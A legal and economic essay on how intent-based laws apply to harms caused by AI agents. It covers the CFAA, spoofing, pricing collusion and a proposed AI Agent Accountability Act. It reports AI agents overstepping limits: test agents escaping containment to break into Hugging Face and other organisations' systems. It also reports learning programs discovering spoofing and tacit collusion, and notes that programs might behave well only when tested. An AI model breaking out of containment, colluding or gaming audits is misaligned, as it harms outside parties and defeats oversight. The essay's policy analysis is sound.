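The closest precedent is a worm that Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released in November 1988. The program copied itself from computer to computer by exploiting security flaws and guessing passwords. Morris wanted to show how weak the security was, and he tried to keep the program from doing harm. Before copying itself to a machine, it checked whether a copy was already there. Morris worried that system administrators would block the worm by making their machines always report a copy, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check each machine. Copies piled up, and computers across the country slowed down or crashed. Dealing with the worm cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000.

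Morris argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The version of the CFAA then in force punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby prevents their authorised use and causes a loss. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, so it was enough that Morris had meant to enter computers where he had no account. The court relied largely on the statute's history, since an earlier version had required a mental element for both the access and the damage, and Congress had removed the second requirement. Congress has since rewritten the provision, but the offence in the last row of the table still works in much the same way.

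The flood of copies was emergent in the sense used here, because Morris had not specified it and it arose from copies of the program interacting with thousands of machines. He was still convicted under a ban on stated conduct, which is evidence against the claim that such bans cannot govern emergent behaviour at all. But only the damage was emergent, since Morris had written the program to break in.

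OpenAI had told its models to hack inside a closed environment, so *Morris* helps a prosecutor with whatever damage followed the entry but does little to prove that anyone intended the entry itself. In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, are more hopeful about using *Morris*. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal court in Georgia found that car owners had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused unintended damage. But Porsche chose to send the update to those cars. In both precedents, a human chose the kind of computer to enter, and the unexpected effects came after the entry.

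Cohen and colleagues' main argument relies on the offence of reckless damage. OpenAI had left its test environment with one link to the outside, through third-party software, and the models found a flaw in that software. They argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and even a restricted route to the internet could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk. They may be right about recklessness, but the statute applies recklessness only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that someone who deliberately runs a hacking agent intentionally accesses every computer the agent enters. That would be hard, because courts resolve serious doubts about the meaning of a criminal law in the defendant's favour (the rule of lenity).

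Even the recklessness is open to dispute. The legal news site Above the Law compares the test to a crash test in which engineers remove the brakes on purpose. It notes that developers routinely remove guardrails to measure hacking ability, and that OpenAI had tried to keep the models contained. It concedes that "It's OK if a robot does it" is not a satisfying response to the harm. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but running the test with a gap in the containment might well have been reckless, depending on what the engineers knew about the gap.

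President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order makes prosecution more likely but doesn't change what the prosecutor has to prove.

### Agents and employees

At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout any long report on the OpenAI incident. He said the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

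This works because an American company can be guilty of a crime that its employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even against instructions. The rule is well established and dates from a 1909 Supreme Court decision. Changing one word therefore adds both a human mind and a rule that counts its acts and intentions as the company's. Ohm's test shows that the CFAA describes the act very well, but the test also supplies these two things, which a prosecution over software lacks.

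According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Ohm acknowledged to the senators that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking law in some cases. He recommended strict liability for developers. He also thought consumer-protection and tort law could already support civil cases, and California has since brought one.

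The substitution also has less predictable results than the OpenAI example suggests. Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Masnick writes that some prompts described everything around the models as simulated, so the models treated the way out as part of the exercise. Human employees whose boss had convinced them that a network was fake would have a good defence, since they would not know the facts that made their access unauthorised. The OpenAI agent would not have this defence, because it called the attack "outside intended scope".

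Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge under the present statute. Nobody at these companies directed or asked for the break-ins. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed. He argued that only the first company this happened to could say it didn't know its models would behave that way, and that after a second, third or fourth incident "we can't say that anymore".

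Kajunju is right that the excuse eventually stops working, but a company that can no longer use it probably still lacks knowledge in the sense the CFAA requires. A car maker knows that some of its cars will kill people next year, but nobody calls those deaths intentional. Knowing that agents sometimes escape is awareness of a risk, which is an element of recklessness. His argument also depends on when the conduct took place. Anthropic found its incidents when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review old test transcripts, and two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything. The break-ins therefore happened before Anthropic could have learned from that disclosure. A company that ran the same kind of test in October 2026, with the same kind of gap, would be in a much weaker position.

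### Who "accesses" a computer

The first appellate decision on agents under the CFAA concerned shopping by the Assistant, an optional agent in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), another law firm's analysis, when a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

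Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, and Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction (a temporary order while the case continues) from a district court in March 2026. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

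The court's argument rested mostly on the word "whoever". The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person, including a company. The court held that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so it could not access anything in the legal sense. Perplexity had not accessed Amazon either, because its servers never communicated with Amazon's. The user had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The judges added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for shopping with an agent, and they invoked the rule of lenity against it.

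At the oral argument, one of the judges, John Hinderaker, asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. The panel did not have to answer that question because it decided the case on access.

The ruling may not apply far beyond the facts of the case. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left tort claims open. It also considered only whether Amazon was likely to win, based on an early record. Cooley notes that the result might change if a company had more control over its agent, if its own servers contacted the website, or if the agent had more autonomy. In comments attached to McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that a provider becomes the legally relevant actor once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line", and that courts will draw the line in different places.

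OpenAI's agents differ from the Assistant in every respect that Cooley lists. They worked in OpenAI's own test environment with no customer's browser in between, and nobody sent them to Hugging Face. If a tool's access counts as access by the person using it, OpenAI is the natural candidate for having accessed Hugging Face, since it built the agents and gave them their task. A prosecutor could then establish access but not intent, because OpenAI wanted its agents to stay in the test environment, whereas a shopper using the Assistant wants to be on Amazon. A court could also decide that access requires a person who chose to enter. On that reading nobody accessed Hugging Face, even though the agents got into its systems.

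### A program that learns to spoof

The hacking statute would still describe a recognisable wrong without its intent requirement. But some bans, such as the American ban on spoofing, use a state of mind to define the wrong itself.

A spoofer who wants to sell at a high price first places a large order to buy. Other traders see the apparent demand and the price rises. The spoofer sells, then cancels the large order before anyone can fill it. Since 2010 the Commodity Exchange Act has banned this in futures markets, defining spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Cancelling an order is legal and common. Market makers, who earn a living by continuously offering to buy and sell, cancel most of their orders as prices move. They differ from spoofers in what they intend when they place an order.

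Intent can be fairly easy to establish when a human designs the scheme. Michael Coscia, the first trader convicted under the ban, had paid a programmer to write his software, and the programmer testified that the large orders were meant to work as decoys. The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction in 2017. But a program that a firm trains by reinforcement learning and rewards only for profit could discover spoofing by itself. Takanobu Mizuta (2020) put a learning program into a simulated market, and it arrived at market manipulation as its best strategy, although its builder had not intended that. Lawyers and computer scientists have suggested several ways to supply the mental element that is missing in such cases.

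**The programmer's knowledge.** Singapore's highest court considered what a programmer knew in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault on its platform in 2017, B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, which required B2C2 to have known that the other side was mistaken. Because only programs had been involved in the trades, the majority considered what the programmer of B2C2's software knew from the time he wrote it until the contracts were made. He had built in the extreme price as a precaution and had not known of any mistake, so B2C2 won. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened.

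The majority's method suited a program that did exactly what its author had written. The author of the learning program knows that it seeks profit but may not know that it places decoy orders, so the firm would not be liable for the first spoofed trade. It could be liable for later trades, because the court considered knowledge up to the time of the contract, not just at the time of programming. Once staff have seen the pattern in the logs and let the program continue, it is fair to say that they intend what it does, but this gives firms a reason not to read their logs.

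**Presumed intent.** Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, call AI programs "risky agents without intentions" in a 2024 essay. They argue that the law should hold such programs to objective standards and hold the people and companies that use them responsible for the results. One way to do this is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. A program that cancels nearly all its large orders would then count as intending to cancel them, but so would a market maker's program, which also foreseeably cancels nearly all its orders. To tell the two apart, a court would also have to look at their effect on prices, which the statutory definition of spoofing does not mention.

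A presumption is also risky in a criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts, because the prosecution has to prove intent. Jurors may still infer intent from the evidence. Ayres and Balkin's proposal therefore fits civil cases better than criminal ones. They offer negligence and strict liability as other objective standards.

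**The system's own intention.** Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, proposed a formal definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Roughly, a system that chose one plan over an alternative did so in order to bring about an outcome if:

expected value of the chosen plan ≤ expected value of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

In other words, if the system would no longer need the plan once it could have the outcome anyway, the outcome was its reason for acting. The full definition also looks for the smallest set of outcomes that meets the condition, so that irrelevant ones drop out. With invented profits, it separates the two trading programs like this:

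| Program | Chosen plan | Alternative | Alternative, with the same price movement guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing program | Place a decoy, sell, cancel: $100 | Just sell: $40 | $102 |
| Market maker | Offer to buy and sell, cancel as prices move: $50 | Make no offers: $0 | $0 |

The spoofing program meets the condition. If the higher price were guaranteed, the program would do slightly better without the decoy, because there is always some risk that somebody fills it. It therefore placed the decoy to move the price. The market maker gains nothing from a guaranteed price movement, since it makes money when people accept its offers. The ban needs to distinguish between these two programs, and a regulator could in principle measure the difference by running each one in a simulated market.

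Any measurement of a program's intention depends on which alternatives the investigator compares. It also requires knowing what the program values, which is much clearer for a program trained on profit than for a language model. Even a perfect measurement would establish the program's intention, not the firm's. After *Amazon v. Perplexity*, an agent is a tool under the CFAA, and the law has no general rule that attributes a tool's purposes to its owner.

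**Recklessness.** A person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A firm might be reckless if it had read Mizuta's paper and released a profit-seeking program without checking for manipulation. But the Commodity Futures Trading Commission said in its 2013 guidance that spoofing requires intent "beyond recklessness". Congress seems to have left recklessness out deliberately, because a neighbouring clause of the same law covers "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading at the close of the market. The Commission also has a broader rule against manipulative devices, which covers reckless conduct. That rule could fit the learning program better, provided the Commission can show deception.

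A firm is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, whether or not it noticed the risk. A negligence standard would cover even the first spoofed trade if a reasonable firm would have tested for spoofing. But the law would have to specify what the firm should have prevented, and naming spoofing would bring intent back in, because spoofing is defined by intent. A regulator could instead describe the pattern, for example large orders that disappear within a fraction of a second whenever small orders on the other side have gone through. A machine can break such a rule without any state of mind, but like other rules of this kind, it would catch some legitimate trading and miss some spoofing.

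The same five approaches give rather different results for the Hugging Face intrusion:

| Source of the mental element | Learned spoofing | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer's knowledge | Covers trades after staff notice the pattern | Staff knew of the hacking test but, on OpenAI's account, not of the break-in |
| Presumed intent | Also covers honest market makers | Works in a civil case if the break-in was foreseeable |
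| System's own intention | Measurable in a simulation | Agents broke in to learn about the scorer, on METR's account, so entry was a means to their goal |
| Recklessness | Not enough for the spoofing ban | Arguable, but the CFAA accepts it only for damage |
| Negligence | Needs a new description of the act | Arguable, and the act needs no new description |

A negligence standard would be the simplest way to fix the ban on hacking, because "entered without permission" still has meaning when nobody intended the entry. Congress would have to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires intentional access and bars civil suits under it for the "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware".

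### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make both the operators and the developers of AI agents liable for hacking, under criminal and civil law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report in Chinese, describes a separate test for each. A developer would be liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. The federal Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

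The operator's test is unclear in this account. If "recklessly" describes the agent, a court would have to decide whether software can be reckless, which is the problem the bill is supposed to solve. Roll Call reports a simpler explanation from Hawley, who wanted to make users liable for reckless deployment and AI companies liable for reckless design. But that doesn't quite match the developer's test, because "should have known" is a negligence standard and covers companies that never noticed the risk.

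OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face case. It knew that its agents might be able to hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. The dispute would therefore be about whether a closed environment with one link to the outside was a reasonable safeguard for agents with their filters off. Engineers can give evidence about that, and nobody would have to establish what an employee or a model was thinking. Like the EU's ban on intimate images, the bill forbids an event and sets a standard for the precautions against it.

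The capability condition may exclude almost no leading developers, because most advanced general-purpose models can now hack to some degree. A developer's liability would then depend entirely on the word "reasonable". This is especially awkward for companies that release open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own machines. 葉 notes that users can strip out the safety restrictions of such models. A court would have to decide whether safeguards that users can remove were reasonable in the first place.

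A "should have known" standard is harder to justify when the penalty is prison, which Murphy has said executives could face if their products cause harm. American courts are reluctant to read a negligence standard into a federal crime, though Congress can write one in if it does so clearly. Even then, imprisoning someone for failing to notice a risk is hard to reconcile with the usual reason for requiring intent, which is to reserve the criminal law for people who chose to do wrong. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by keeping "should have known" for civil cases and requiring recklessness for criminal ones.

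Bailey doubts that rewriting the CFAA for agents would help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. That is a fair point about drafting, but a general duty to contain any software capable of breaking into computers would also be neutral. Ohm, by contrast, prefers strict liability, which would remove the inquiry into fault altogether. The most immediate objection is probably political. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee that held the September hearing stressed competition with China, and President Trump has urged restraint in regulating AI.

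Hawley's press release of October 1, carried by Targeted News Service, says that the senators "announced" the bill, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported the same day that they had introduced it. It had not become law by early December 2026. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

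## Harm without a forbidden act: pricing algorithms that learn not to compete

Premise 3 concerns harms that arise from many individually lawful steps. Pricing software is the best-studied example. Two sellers who never contact each other can each use a program that sets only that seller's prices, and still end up charging almost as much as a cartel.

### Why high prices alone are lawful

The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. European Union law forbids agreements between companies and also "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without quite reaching an agreement. If two petrol station owners agree on a price by phone, they break both laws. If each owner instead watches the other's sign and concludes that a price cut would only start a price war, they may charge the same high price without breaking either law. Economists call this tacit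 collusion, and in 1993 the US Supreme Court described it as "not in itself unlawful".

American courts were once less insistent on an agreement. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite rulings from 1939 and 1946 that found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement. They give two reasons for the change. The first is that courts cannot read sellers' minds, so they struggle to distinguish tacit collusion from independent decisions that merely take rivals into account, whereas overt communication leaves evidence. The second is that a remedy is hard to devise. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote in 1988 that such pricing was undesirable but asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

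The European Court of Justice takes a similar position. Since the 1970s it has held that companies may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, provided they have no direct or indirect contact aimed at influencing one another. In *Wood Pulp* (1993) it held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else could plausibly explain them. EU law also forbids dominant companies from charging unfair prices, but that rule is little use against several sellers when none dominates the market.

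### How two programs learn to keep prices high

The idea that pricing programs might learn tacit collusion by themselves dates from about 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues made it a serious concern with an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated a market in which two programs sold similar products and each chose one of 15 prices in every period.

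The programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table with an estimate of the long-run value of charging each price after each possible pair of prices in the previous period, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After every period a program updated one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next period)

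α controls how far a single result moves the estimate, and δ, which was 0.95 in the main experiment, controls how much future profit counts. At first the programs chose prices at random. Over time they experimented less and usually chose the price with the highest estimate.

The last term of the formula allows a program to learn not to cut its price. A price cut wins customers at once, but it also changes the pair of prices to which the rival's program will respond. If the rival responds with a low price, profit in the next period is low, and the update lowers the program's estimate of the cut's value. After enough repetitions, the program rates a cut below keeping its price high. The rival's program learns in the same way, and nobody writes a rule into either program to punish price cuts.

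To see what the programs had learned, Calvano's team waited until their behaviour was stable and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price ended up worse off.

The paper gives its demand formula, so one can calculate what is at stake. If each unit costs $1 to make, profits per 100 potential customers are:

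| Situation | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competition, where neither seller gains by changing its price alone | $1.47 | $22.29 |
| A full cartel | $1.92 | $33.75 |
| A typical price that the programs learned | $1.78 | $32.30 |
| One seller cuts its price | $1.62 against $1.78 | $35.51 for the seller that cuts |
| The next period, after the rival responds | about $1.54 | $25.01 |

The cut brings in an extra $3.21 once and costs $7.29 in the following period, with smaller losses until prices recover.

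Calvano's team measured collusion with a profit-gain index:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 under full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. At the learned price of $1.78, it is (32.30 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.87. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, and the average index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. For one representative combination, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Early laboratory studies with human sellers rarely found tacit collusion among three sellers and almost never among four, though some later studies did.

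Two checks count against the possibility that prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn that a cut would be profitable. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could punish the other, most of the extra profit disappeared. When they reduced δ to 0.35, so that future punishment hardly mattered, the index fell to 0.16.

### Petrol stations, language models and traders

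The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that bought it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. A shorter article with the same title (Clark and Ershov, 2023) explains the method. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of four measures, such as the number of price changes a day and the speed of response to rivals, shifted within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017. Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the economists used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt.

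"Algorithmic Pricing and Competition", a study of German petrol stations, estimates that adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, in which case the increase was almost 40%. Stations in those areas also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Better demand forecasting would not explain this pattern, because it should also raise margins at stations with no competitors.

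The study does not establish whether each program learned to collude independently, because nobody knows which software each station used. If one company supplied all the stations in a town, the shared supplier might explain the result. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies involved.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) repeated Calvano's experiment with language models. They told each model in ordinary language to maximise long-term profit, without describing demand or mentioning that its competitor was also a program. The models could communicate only through their prices. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and the result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2.

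Small changes to the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price would sell more units. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level. Models given the first version also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected the prices, the researchers reset a run to an earlier point and replaced the model's written reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars. The model then chose substantially higher prices.

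*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) moved the experiment to a financial market. Its trading programs were given an asset's true value and could profit from that information until the price revealed it. Traders in this position earn more if they all trade cautiously, but each can gain by trading more than the others. When there was little random trading to obscure the price, the programs learned to punish one another much as Calvano's did. Their profit-gain index was about 0.75, which in this market meant profits only about 10% above the competitive level.

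When there was a lot of random trading, the programs earned high profits without any punishment. If an aggressive trade did badly by chance, the program gave such trades a very low estimated value, stopped making them, and never learned that they were usually profitable. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the one that relies on punishment "artificial intelligence".

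In the Bloomberg column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" The dispute is partly about vocabulary, and other investors lose money either way. But where no punishment is involved, Calvano's definition supports Brown, because it reserves the word for prices that depend on reward and punishment.

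### How realistic the experiments are

Economists disagree about how much of this would happen outside a simulation. Hartline and colleagues report that den Boer and co-authors examined Calvano's algorithm in detail in 2022 and concluded that the simulations gave too little evidence that such programs systematically learn collusive strategies. The programs also learned slowly. At a middling setting, they needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, or about eight years at five minutes a period. They started to raise prices well before that, but they learned strategies specific to their opponent. When the researchers paired them with new opponents, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, although it then recovered more than ten times as fast as it had first risen.

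Newer programs largely remove the objection that learning to collude takes too long. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more advanced learning method that can choose any price, and found that it can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six months at the same pace. The collusion was less robust, since punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. Where punishments did not deter cuts to high prices, however, a seller could typically gain only hundredths of a percent by making one. Language models need no such training period. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing.

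A more serious objection is that most experiments use identical programs. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers in a market of language models:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with good data on the rival's past prices, one with poor data | 7% |
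| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2% or 8%, depending on whether the program keeps learning |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

These experiments give little reason to worry about a town with five competing shops that use different software. They give more reason to worry about a market with two or three sellers, especially if the sellers buy from the same few AI companies. Differences between sellers don't always help customers. In Keppo's experiment, the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites work by Brown and MacKay (2023) showing that all sellers' prices rise when only some of them adopt faster pricing technology.

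The sellers may not need to be competitors. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a study by Affonso (2026) in which an online platform and the sellers on it independently learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. Price-fixing law would fit this awkwardly because it usually targets rivals who should have been competing.

### Treating a shared service as the agreement

Existing law applies most easily when competitors use the same pricing service. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential information about their leases and that its software used this information to align their rents. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy because the competitors coordinate through a central company without having to talk to each other. *Regulation of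 Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) quotes Merrick Garland, then Attorney General, as saying that sharing the information through software "does not immunize this scheme from Sherman Act liability".

The department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025, with no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. RealPage agreed not to use competitors' non-public data when its software recommends a rent, and to train its models on such data only once it is at least a year old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that had limited rent cuts, and to accept a court-appointed monitor.

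This approach needs no new statute, since it forbids the exchange of confidential data. It is much weaker when competitors share only a supplier. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), guests sued Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. On appeal, the guests no longer relied on a claim that the hotels had conspired with each other, and the Ninth Circuit held that the separate licences did not restrain trade.

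The theory also does not cover programs that learn separately. Calvano's programs received only the prices that each had charged in the previous period, which any customer could also have seen. Keppo and colleagues read their result on unequal data as support for the RealPage case, and it does suggest that information about rivals helps models to coordinate. But they restricted data on rivals' past prices, and the settlement still lets landlords look at advertised rents.

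### Statutes on common pricing algorithms

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, forbids using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also forbids coercing anyone to adopt the price that such an algorithm recommends. A common pricing algorithm is any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Two shops might be using one if they separately ask the same commercial language model to set their prices and each gives it the other's advertised prices. They would still not break the law without a conspiracy or coercion.

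The statute may have more effect through a change in procedure. Someone suing under California's antitrust law now only has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, and doesn't also have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. More cases will therefore reach the stage where companies have to hand over documents, but a plaintiff must still prove a conspiracy to win.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only rental housing but goes further. It treats landlords as having agreed not to compete if they set rents, knowingly or with reckless disregard, on the advice of software that collects rents or similar data from two or more owners and recommends prices. The law does not distinguish between public and private data, so courts might read it to cover a landlord whose own program gathers competitors' advertised rents.

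In 2024, San Francisco banned rent-setting software that uses competitors' non-public data. The ordinance does not cover programs that learn from public prices alone. Hartline and colleagues describe it as an outright ban on algorithmic pricing in the rental market, which overstates its scope, and object that it also excludes software that promotes competition.

### Forbidding programs with certain properties

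Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested in 2018 that the law should forbid sellers from using pricing programs with certain properties, such as a tendency to punish price cuts. Courts look for communication between human sellers because their pricing strategies exist only in their heads, but a program's strategy can be inspected, at least in principle. Under Harrington's proposal, a single seller could break the law even if it had never heard of its competitor's software.

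The property is difficult to define. Cutting a price because a rival has cut theirs is ordinary competition, and a ban on doing so would protect high prices. Calvano's experiment suggests that a regulator could test for overshooting. After a small forced price cut, both programs went on to charge even less than the cut price, which makes sense as punishment but is hard to explain as matching. However, this test would miss a program that matches every cut instantly and exactly, which may discourage cuts just as well. It would also miss Dou's "artificially stupid" traders, which do not punish anyone.

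Hartline and colleagues criticise both of the ways to check a program for a forbidden property. An inspector can read the code, but a neural network's code gives little information about its behaviour. An inspector can also run the program on invented market data, but there are far too many possible inputs to try, and a program might behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Clark and Ershov are more optimistic about simulated tests as a complement to investigations after the event.

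Code is even less informative when a language model sets prices, because the same model can price very differently under two sets of instructions that both look innocent. Banning specific phrases would not help much, since neither set of instructions in the experiment by Fish and colleagues suggested collusion. An instruction to avoid collusion did affect the models Keppo and colleagues tested. Companies still cannot use the opacity of their software as an excuse. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in remarks quoted by Fish and colleagues.

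### Auditing prices for regret

Jason Hartline and his co-authors propose testing the program's prices and leaving the program itself alone. A seller's regret is the extra profit it would have earned by pricing differently while everything else, including its rivals' prices, stayed the same. In the market described earlier, two sellers who both charge $1.78 earn $32.30 each. Either could have earned $35.51 by charging $1.62, the best of the 15 allowed prices, so each has a regret of $3.21 per period. Regret is zero at the competitive price, because no other price would have earned more.

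Regret is useful here because the calculation ignores retaliation. A program has high regret if it passes up a profitable price cut, whether it has learned that the cut would start a price war or has never learned that the cut would be profitable. The audit therefore does not depend on punishment, agreement or intent.

A seller may have good reasons to charge different prices at different times, so the audit uses a stricter measure called calibrated regret:

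calibrated regret = average profit after the best replacement of each price − average actual profit

The replacement must be consistent. For example, the auditor may change every price of 66 cents to 60 cents, but may not use hindsight to pick a separate price for each customer.

Hartline and colleagues give an example that shows why this matters. Two sellers have costs of 10 and 20 cents, and customers value each product at anything from nothing to $1. The second seller always charges 66 cents. The first can recognise customers who value both products at 50 cents or less, and charges them 30 cents and everyone else 66 cents. Working out the first seller's profits gives:

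| First seller's pricing | Profit per 1,000 customers |
|---|---|
| Actual: 30 cents to low-value customers, 66 cents to the rest | $178 |
| Best single price for everyone, about 52 cents | $177 |
| 30 cents to low-value customers, about 52 cents to the rest | $197 |

The seller would pass if the auditor compared its profit only with that of the best single price, because the profit it makes by recognising poorer customers would hide its overcharging of the others. It fails when the auditor uses calibrated regret, which is $19 per 1,000 customers.

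Nobody knows how much a seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. The original audit therefore required programs to try every price occasionally and record the probability of choosing each one, so that an auditor could estimate sales at the other prices. The 2025 version drops this requirement. For prices that a seller never tries, the auditor assumes the sales figures that make the seller's regret highest while still fitting the data, which gives sellers who want to pass a reason to collect good evidence.

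Honest sellers should be able to comply. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) surveys families of pricing methods that provably reach the competitive equilibrium. A seller with a badly designed program could fail the audit without colluding, but Hartline and colleagues argue that a business has little reason to use a program that reduces its profit. They acknowledge that the audit needs a lot of data, so it suits sellers in busy online markets better than, say, landlords who sign a few leases a year.

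A harder problem is that regret depends on the seller's costs, which the regulator may not know. The audit passes a seller if its prices would make sense at any cost in a plausible range. In the earlier market, $1.78 would be the right competitive response for a seller whose costs were about $1.35. If the regulator considers that figure plausible, a seller charging that price whose real cost is $1 passes with no regret. Hartline and colleagues found that simulated Q-learning programs failed the audit when the regulator knew their costs precisely and passed when the range of plausible costs was too wide. They recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in each industry, so the audit cannot be entirely mechanical.

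Only Harrington's proposal and the audit clearly cover separate programs with no common data or supplier. Each would forbid a new act that one seller can commit alone. Premise 3 is therefore accurate about competition law as courts now apply it, but it does not limit what a legislature could ban. The audit is the better of the two because it also covers high prices that involve no punishment and does not require anyone to understand the program.

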